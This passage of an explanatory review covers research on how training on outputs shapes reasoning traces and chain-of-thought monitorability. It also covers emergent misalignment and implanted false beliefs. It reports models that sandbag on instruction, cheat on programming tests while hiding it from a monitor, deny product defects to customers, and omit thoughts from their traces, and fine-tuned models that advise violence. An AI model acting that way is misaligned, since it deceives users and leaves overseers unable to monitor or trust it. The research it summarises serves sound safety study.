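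Mendi and Bent also used linear probes to find when the decision can be decoded. In the untrained model, a probe applied just before the trace had an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the prompt. The probe's AUROC was about the same three-quarters of the way through the trace and reached 0.976 at the end. In the model trained on the decision token, which answered without a trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 at the end of the prompt.

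They conclude that the reasoning model forms its decision during the trace and the trained model forms it at the prompt. But both high figures come from positions close to where the model writes its decision, and Han and colleagues' puzzle experiments showed how easily a probe there can detect the upcoming word. The low figures are more informative because they suggest that the untrained model had not formed its decision for most of the trace. However, with full conversations instead of the short reconstructed ones, the probe found a modest signal before the trace began.

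Mendi and Bent report probing the trained model only in direct mode. To learn whether decision training also makes the model decide earlier in reasoning mode, someone would have to probe it at the prompt, before it writes a reasoning trace.

Another probe predicted the kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. It was right 50.6% of the time before the trace and 33.5% at the end of it (chance is 20%). The model seems to represent what is wrong in a conversation as it reads and to determine later whether to speak. Chat models likewise represent the harm in a request before they begin to refuse.

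### Training on the explanation instead of the answer

A model can also be trained on text that comes after its answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, asked models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Software can stop the model once it has answered, so the justification doesn't have to be generated. The request alone improved the answers in 83% of comparisons across ten open models and nine tests.

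They then fine-tuned the models on about 3,500 mathematics problems, masking the answer and computing the loss only on the justification. This is the reverse of answer-only training, but it can still affect how the model answers through the backward terms that Wu and colleagues isolated.

Sin and colleagues compared this loss with one that also covered the answer on three models, using three runs of each. The table shows accuracy averaged over a mathematics competition (AMC 10), GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The first two columns show the models before fine-tuning.

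| Model | Direct answer | Asked to justify | Trained on the justification | Trained on answer and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.1% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 34.6% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 43.9% |

Models trained on the justification alone, with the answer left out of the loss, were more accurate than models trained on both in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. In this comparison, training on the justification added almost nothing, since those models scored within half a point of the same models before fine-tuning, when simply asked to justify their answers. Training on the answer as well lowered accuracy below where it was before fine-tuning in all nine cases.

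Sin and colleagues suggest that a loss on the answer leads a model to overfit to predicting answers. This is plausible for problems too hard to solve in a single step, because the model can lower its loss by memorising answers or learning to guess. In their wider comparison of ten models and nine tests, training on the justification beat the request alone in 73% of cases. Many of those gains were under one point, though the largest was 7.5 points.

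The source of the justifications also mattered on GPQA. Mistral-Small-24B scored 40.2% when asked to justify its answers. Training on justifications it had written itself raised this to 45.2%, while training on a stronger model's justifications lowered it to 36.4%. On the other three tests in that comparison, the two trained versions scored within about a point of each other.

### Learning from another model's text

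To investigate why better explanations can make a model worse, researchers in 2026 fine-tuned models on other models' replies to everyday requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and on following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics that requires long reasoning. Qwen models got worse at this even when the replies came from stronger models, so the decline wasn't simply a result of copying a weaker model's mistakes.

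The researchers tentatively blame the change in reasoning style. A model develops habits of phrasing, layout and checking during its own training, and it may reason badly when it has to write like another model. Their best evidence is that a little more training usually restored most of the model's performance. This training used everyday requests unrelated to the tests, with replies the model had written before the fine-tuning. So few unrelated examples could hardly have retaught it mathematics. Starting the fine-tuned model's solutions with a few words from the original model also helped.

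Another experiment is evidence against general damage to the weights. The researchers trained a model on its own replies under one label and another model's replies under a second label. It got worse at mathematics only when the prompt contained the second label. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was still somewhat impaired after retraining on its own replies when the researchers updated all its weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

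*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in Qwen3-14B trained only on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning often weakened the model's general abilities and substantially shifted its hidden states and word choice, while reinforcement learning largely preserved them. The paper's later version attributes the difference to whether a model learns from text it produced itself, regardless of the training method.

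Some of the damage also depends on the length of training and the learning rate. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, models fine-tuned on long traces first got worse at other subjects and then recovered as training continued, so testing too early would overstate the harm. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate avoids much of the loss.

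### When the trace and the answer disagree

If another model's style is the problem, a developer could let the model write its own reasoning trace and train only the answer. This may become necessary if future models reason in text that people can't read or imitate. Researchers tried this approach in 2026 with gpt-oss-20b. They told the model to fail olympiad mathematics problems on purpose, then tried to recover its real ability by training it on GPT-4.1 nano's answers to other tasks.

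Training gpt-oss on these answers, placed after its own traces, made it worse at mathematics even when nobody told it to fail. The traces and answers often didn't match. In one example, the trace describes finding prime factors with a sieve, but the program that follows computes a greatest common divisor. The loss covered only the program, so training rewarded the model for departing from its plan. The damage nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the mismatched examples, and it grew when they made the traces more detailed. A model trained this way may keep writing sensible plans but follow them less often, which a count of valid traces would not detect.

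Leaving the trace empty in training avoided this conflict and recovered much of the hidden ability. But the training also made the model worse at following any instruction in its system message, including the instruction to fail, so the method may not work on a model that underperforms without being instructed to. Such a model could also answer well when the trace is empty, as it was in training, but fail again when it can reason.

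The researchers also tried RL, rewarding reasoning traces that made the target answer more likely. This recovered most of the model's ability when the targets were gpt-oss's own honest answers to olympiad problems, but failed when they were GPT-4.1 nano's answers.

### Habit, style and ability

These experiments suggest a way to tell whether fine-tuning changed a model's habits, style or ability. If the model does as well as before whenever it completes a trace, it has lost the habit of completing one. If a few of its own old replies on unrelated subjects restore its performance, fine-tuning had changed its style. If neither applies, the remaining explanation is a loss of ability, though the ability may only be harder to bring back.

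By this standard, most of the documented losses are in habit or style. Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B still solved mathematics problems when they finished their traces, and the models trained on another model's replies were easy to restore. The distilled Llama model is the most likely to have lost ability, because it kept writing traces but got more answers wrong. Nobody has reported whether retraining it on its own earlier text would restore its accuracy. The same check would help explain why the distilled Qwen model lost 17 points on reasoning tests after refusal training without the new reasoning steps.

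The clearest gain in ability is in Qwen3-8B's decisions about when to speak. Before training, the model could not make these decisions well with or without a reasoning trace. After training, it could, but only when it answered without a trace. Training on a single output token had changed the computation behind the decision without improving the model's written reasoning about it.

For the poison-gas model, the most immediate concern is the habit of leaving the trace empty. If its developer fine-tunes it on thousands of dangerous requests, each with an empty trace and a short refusal, the model might still know chemistry and be able to plan a synthesis, but stop writing the reasoning that its developer would most want to read. In Twist and colleagues' experiments, traces often disappeared most completely on the subject of the training data, which here is dangerous requests.

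## What changes when reinforcement learning rewards the answer or the reasoning?

If the developer of the poison-gas model uses reinforcement learning (RL) instead, the model writes its own traces, and no training example teaches it to leave them empty. The developer still has to decide whether the reward depends on the answer alone or on the trace as well. Both choices train the trace, because under the policy gradient a reward on the answer also makes the trace before it more or less likely. But traces that lead to the same answer can earn different rewards only if the reward depends on the trace as well.

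### What a reader can learn from a trace

Most studies of this question measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can predict properties of the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. The reader, called a monitor, is usually another language model. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the written reasoning can omit most of the computation behind an answer and still include the information the monitor needs.

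Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a study from OpenAI, use this score:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and TNR is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

Some of their tests add an influence to the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect that it affected the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time, but 85% of the time when the prompt includes a hint that a professor favours D. The model would have given some of those D answers anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. But the hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85, so the monitor gets full credit on true positive rate (TPR) if it flags at least that share of the D answers, about 71%.

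### Rewarding only the answer

OpenAI argues that RL leaves the chain of thought as a private space, where nothing the model writes is penalized. Earlier studies found that monitorability often rises early in training on checkable answers, even though the training doesn't reward it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested when this rise happens.

Qwen3-4B and a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 800 steps of GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Each version of a model trained on a different set of problems. A monitor then read the traces that the models wrote for questions with planted hints. The table shows the average change in g-mean² for the two models.

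| Training problems | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| All | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because each one compares the starting model with the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps. Random variation between checkpoints would produce a gain even if training had no effect. The differences between rows are more informative. Instruction-following problems helped most early on and also helped when they came last. After 600 steps on the other subjects and 600 on instructions, the distilled model peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420 for the version that never trained on instructions. Part of that difference may come from the 400 extra steps.

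Improvement at a task correlated only weakly with becoming easier to monitor, and the correlation was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. Training on science even made Qwen3-4B's traces slightly less informative on science questions.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that the answers had come to depend more on the traces. At checkpoints with higher monitorability, both the trace and the answer tended to attend more to the prompt, but the answer tended to attend less to the trace. The hints were in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt could mention them more often without relying more on its written reasoning. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

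A second test, in which the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it, suggests the opposite. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on this test tended to have high monitorability, though the pattern was less consistent in the distilled model. This test deserves more weight than the attention figures because it intervenes on the trace, while attention weights alone don't show what an answer depends on.

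Monitorability also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. In the distilled model, it averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and only 0.21 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved too few of the hard problems for the reward to have much effect. This fits the earlier point that GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples that are all wrong.

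### Larger training runs

Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two OpenAI training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose at first and then stayed largely steady, except for a notable drop midway through the Codex Max run. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. They conclude that RL does not materially reduce monitorability at this scale, but stress that they had only two runs.

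Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* takes the contrary view that training on outputs may also shape the reasoning trace, because models do not sharply separate the two.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, including its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. On several tests the gap largely closes when the traces are equally long, but on two it remains. In one of those two, a patient's own guess shifts Astra's diagnosis, but Astra gives what looks like an independent reason in its trace.

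OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade the traces directly in any significant part of Astra's training. If so, avoiding direct grading is not enough to keep traces informative. The comparison doesn't show that RL caused the decline, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

### When the reward depends on the trace

In the policy gradient, a reward that depends only on the answer is $R(a)$. If the scoring program or reward model also takes the trace as input, the reward becomes $R(c, a)$, and two traces that lead to the same answer can receive different rewards.

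Suppose the poison-gas model refuses all eight times in a GRPO group. If the reward depends only on the answer, all the advantages are zero. But suppose a reward model scores the traces, giving 1.00 to the six that mention a safety rule and 0.99 to the other two. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages become about +0.58 and −1.73, the same as for six correct and two wrong answers. Training then pushes the model to mention the rule, whether or not the rule affects its decision to refuse.

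*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier experiments in which penalising flagged thoughts reduced mentions of misconduct more than the misconduct itself. For this reason, some developers try to avoid basing rewards on reasoning traces, though they sometimes do so by accident.

According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic's priorities on this were unclear.

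Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have caught the latest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%, although the person checking would have to know what to look for. The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

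How much the exposed traces changed depends on what the reward favoured, and a reward that ignored the exposed text would have had no direct effect on its wording. A narrow pressure may also have only a narrow effect. When Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics in its traces, monitorability dropped slightly on only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect that the topics seldom came up in training, so a pressure that applied more often could have a larger effect.

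### Tendency and need

Redwood Research distinguishes between a model's tendency to write a thought down and its need to do so to finish the task. Redwood expects training against the trace to affect mostly the tendency. A model can easily learn to omit a thought it didn't need to write down, but to omit a necessary step it would have to learn to do that step in its hidden states.

The poison-gas model probably doesn't need to write that a request is dangerous in order to recognise the danger, but it may need to write out a synthesis in order to plan it. A reward that discouraged both kinds of text could remove the remark about danger without affecting the model's ability to recognise it. Removing the written plan would be harder and might make the model worse at planning.

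Redwood reports no experiment to support this judgement, but some of Guan and colleagues' results fit it. In one set of their tests, the model's tools fail or essential information is missing, and the model misbehaves if it pretends to have done the task. Such a lie takes little reasoning, and some traces from these tests contained no sign of it for the monitor to find. In the other tests of misbehaviour, the few misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels.

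Models also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle describes the same trend. Training can more easily remove thoughts that a model no longer needs to write down.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt also guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He suspects the main cause is the broader effect of training on outputs, and possibly early training examples in which a model clearly reasons about something without writing it in the trace. He does not think the accidental exposures are the main cause.

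### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues reward the trace for how much information it carries about the output that follows, without judging its content. Their objective is the conditional mutual information between the two, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

To estimate it, they have the model write $n$ traces and outputs for the same prompt, as GRPO does anyway. They then use the model's own probabilities to check how likely each output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after all the traces in the group:

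$$r_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\log \frac{p(a_i \mid x, c_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid x, c_k)}$$

Here $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$. Suppose the output is a single token, either "refuse" or "help", and the model writes four traces. It refuses with probability 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average probability of refusal is 0.3, so if the model refuses after the first trace, the reward for that trace is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.10. If the probability were 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be $\log 1 = 0$, however sensible the traces were, because the prompt alone would predict the refusal equally well.

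The formula contains only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label an output as correct or harmful. Anwar and colleagues want to avoid such labels because developers can't list every kind of misbehaviour in advance, and because a reward from a particular monitor could teach the model to evade that monitor.

A model could raise this reward in unhelpful ways, so the researchers add two safeguards. They cap the reward within each group, which directs training towards the least informative traces. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could learn to use an innocent phrase as a code for a particular output. As with loss masks, the reward applies only to the trace's tokens and the penalty only to the output's tokens, but both still update shared weights.

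### Results on damaged and ordinary models

The researchers first tried to repair models whose traces had become less informative. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor. Another was gpt-oss-120b, which had learned from training documents to deny product defects to customers and conceal its reasons. For comparison, they also trained each model with a reward for longer traces.

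| | Before repair | Mutual information | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Defects denied to customers | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

The monitor's false alarms on honest programs rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, so it did not catch more cheating just by flagging everything. Longer traces don't explain the results either. In the programming experiment, the two methods produced traces of nearly the same length. In the customer experiment, rewarding length reduced denials, but the model also refused to answer in 67% of the cases with a defect.

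A third experiment started with a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to shorten its reasoning. A language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility, and the average score on GPQA-Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 after that training. The new objective recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. The reward for length was competitive with the new objective here, which makes sense if the main problem was that the traces had become too short.

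The method also helped an undamaged model. Anwar and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on three sets of harmful requests, then used a monitor to predict from part of a trace whether the answer would be safe. On HarmBench, one of the sets, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. A linear probe on the hidden state at the same point improved from 71.4% to 80.2%. Gains on the other two sets were smaller, and the traces became slightly shorter on all three.

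### Better reasoning or a better report?

Anwar and colleagues describe two ways for a trace to become more informative. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its trace now shows what the model is doing. In replacement, the model writes a different trace and behaves differently as a result.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much less cheating and better detection each contributed. Before the repair, about 85% of all programs contained cheating that the monitor missed. Afterwards, about 17% did. If cheating had fallen as it did but the monitor had caught the same share of it as before, the figure would have been 26%. So about 59 of the 68 points came from less cheating and 9 or 10 from better detection. For the product defects, the share of undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2%, and better detection accounts for roughly 13 of those 32 points.

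To find out what had changed in the programming model, the researchers had each version write code after a trace from the other. The improvement came mainly from the new version's traces. The old version wrote correct code when given one of them, and switching which version wrote the code after the same trace made little difference. The model had therefore kept the ability to program honestly, and the repair made it do so more often, as in the earlier arithmetic example.

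In these two experiments, the outputs also came to depend more on the traces and agree with them more closely. Many of the original model's traces had described a general solution, while the program hard-coded the expected test results. On the harmful requests, however, cutting the trace short affected the outcome no more than before. The traces there became more useful partly because fewer of them contained a plan to comply that the answer didn't carry out.

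These results don't show how the hidden computation changed. The probe's improvement shows the hidden states predict the outcome better, but those states also contain information about the text the model has just written, and the researchers did not intervene on them. It is also unclear whether the gains would survive further training.

### Control over the trace

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested how well models follow instructions about their reasoning traces, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Across 13 models, the share of traces that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

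Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more RL reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, control fell more than tenfold during RL on mathematics. Anwar and colleagues used part of the same test to check their own method and, after adjusting for length, found no meaningful increase in control.

The low scores may partly reflect how predictably models begin their traces. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) links low control to low entropy in the first few tokens, meaning that a model nearly always opens the same way. Changing those tokens restored a significant part of the control, so at least some of the failures stem from how the trace opens, which a small intervention can change. Similarly, the opening words of a chat model's reply largely determine whether it refuses.

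By September 2026, OpenAI had a model with far more control. Looking only at traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of traces, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from March, because they cover only traces of similar length and leave out some of the tasks. But OpenAI gave all three models the same test, so the increase between them is clear.

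Astra's control also rose during RL, whereas the Olmo model's fell. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it is quite confident that changes in architecture are not responsible. It finds that the increase is associated with the ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace.

In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes little or no written reasoning, so the model could fill its trace with something unrelated. Astra therefore seems able to leave out thoughts that it tends to write down but doesn't need to. OpenAI found no evidence that it can do this when a task requires written reasoning.

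## When does training on outputs change a model more widely?

Most of the training described so far changed behaviour close to its examples, and in one case it added little more than a wrapper around an existing ability. But some models trained on one narrow kind of output also behaved differently on subjects that never came up in that training. This is the strongest evidence against the view that training on outputs changes only the words a model produces.

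### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers. Each answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and told users to electrocute themselves.

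*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues used. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control used the same insecure code as the original dataset, so what the model learned from that code depended on the request before it.

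The effect is smaller than the best-known examples suggest. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they chose in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). Training on insecure code raised GPT-4o's misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on these sentences and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. When given a sentence to finish about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a DeepSeek model trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

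Other kinds of bad answers have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. When asked for ways to make quick money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

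Models vary greatly in how susceptible they are. Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned in both of their runs. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them only on subjects outside each dataset. If a model shows some bad behaviour at a rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

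so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always behaves badly. Averaged over eight behaviours and all the datasets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

Other factors may have affected the results at both ends of this range. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may simply be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the low-rank adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have limited what it could learn. An average can also hide a change in one behaviour. For example, Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception.

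### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what bad car advice and bad legal advice had in common inside the model. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the model's hidden states.

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment, with no more than 10% of answers becoming incoherent. This passes the second of the four tests, because changing the hidden states changed the behaviour.

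Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other traits. The hidden states can change at a lower share of bad training data than the answers do. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

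In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the bad character was already in the model before fine-tuning.

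Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that if fine-tuning had switched on a generally evil character, the models' answers should be about equally bad on every subject. Instead, the fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts whose hidden states in the original model were close to those of the training data. The correlation between distance from the training data and "evilness" averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure somewhat overstates the link, because the researchers picked the best layer for each combination and averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20.

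The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The internal directions behind the misalignment differed too, so a single direction can't explain every case. A version of the open model Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Erasing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but erasing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

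Their comparison with role-play is less convincing. When they told models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is different from adopting a persona. But that average combines −0.66 for Olmo with +0.69 for a Gemma model, and Olmo's correlation was almost the same with fine-tuning (−0.65). The two accounts may also be compatible, since fine-tuning could bring out a bad character more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

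### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues show that how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers can depend strongly on the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked the same questions but told the model to put its answer in a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

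A toy model suggests why this happens. The log-odds of a harmful answer are $-4 + u + vc$, where $c$ is 1 for a coding request and 0 for ordinary chat, and the weights $u$ and $v$ start at zero. At first, the model gives harmful answers 1.8% of the time for both coding requests and chat. If every training example is a harmful answer to a coding request, $u$ and $v$ get the same gradient and rise together. Once both reach 4, the rate is 98% for coding requests and 50% for chat, although chat never appeared in training.

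Adding harmless chat to the training data holds $u$ near zero, so $v$ has to rise to 8 for the model to fit the code. The model therefore learns to give harmful answers when a prompt resembles code. The rate for ordinary chat stays at 1.8%, but a chat question that looks halfway like code, with $c = 0.5$, gets a harmful answer 50% of the time.

The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. One of the original controls, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes, also caused some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the training requests, though GPT-4o showed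 almost no such effect.

Further training on good examples removes much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 small steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding format, about ten times the rate without it. A standard evaluation would probably miss a rate this low.

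Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason to be cautious about quick recoveries. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of harmful ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the answers were similar in length, the harmful advice could misalign the model again, so its apparent resistance had depended on a superficial difference in length.

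### Does the written reasoning change as well?

In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models with reasoning switched off and tested them with it on. Training data of this kind contains no reasoning traces, so if the traces change, training on outputs has affected the written reasoning through the shared weights. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in this work, the misalignment rate was about 42% for Qwen3-32B after training on bad medical advice, and 0% to 9% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Training on insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B.

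Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to train OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one subject, such as health or law. The model became misaligned on other subjects too, especially in a version without any safety training. The original o3-mini's traces often identified it as ChatGPT. After the training, some traces referred to other characters instead, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona.

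This is less direct evidence than traces from a model trained with reasoning off, because RL also reinforces the traces that lead to rewarded answers. But the grader gave only a score, with no description of a persona, so these characters must have come from what the model had already learned.

### Implanted facts

Training can also change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

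- Prompting. The system message states the fact as persuasively as possible.
- Mechanistic editing. An algorithm changes selected weights so that the model completes particular sentences differently.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning. The model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

A model that had only memorised a sentence would repeat it when asked about cakes and ignore it elsewhere. The researchers tested generality by giving the model tasks where the false fact matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that someone had trained it on something false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns. They also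 used probes to check whether the hidden states for the false fact resembled those for true statements.

Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompting passed the tests of generality, but the model often abandoned the fact under pressure. Document training usually passed both kinds of test, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity instead of the inverse-square law. A model trained on that false law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when criticising a text. Training had changed how the model did the calculation, but the correct law was still available to it.

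The probe results were less clear. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted facts as true after document training, but also after prompting, so it could not distinguish a lasting change from one that gives way under pressure. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to tell them apart. It detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Even when the probe detects a false fact, the model doesn't necessarily treat that fact as false, since the probe may be responding to quirks of the invented documents.

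The implanted facts also affected written reasoning. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training on Qwen3-32B and had it look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the model's reliance on the false facts. In one trace, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. The training documents were articles and textbooks, not reasoning traces, so the model applied what it learned from them in a different kind of text.

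*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise, in which training teaches a model to accept whatever facts appear inside a special tag. This worked better than ordinary prompting but held up less well in an argument than document training. The comparison is uneven because the tagged version used 200 to 500 documents per fact, while document training used 10,000.

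### What a model's choices depend on

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One might write honest reports because its developers want honesty, and another because it has learned that honest reports score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, used implanted facts to tell such models apart.

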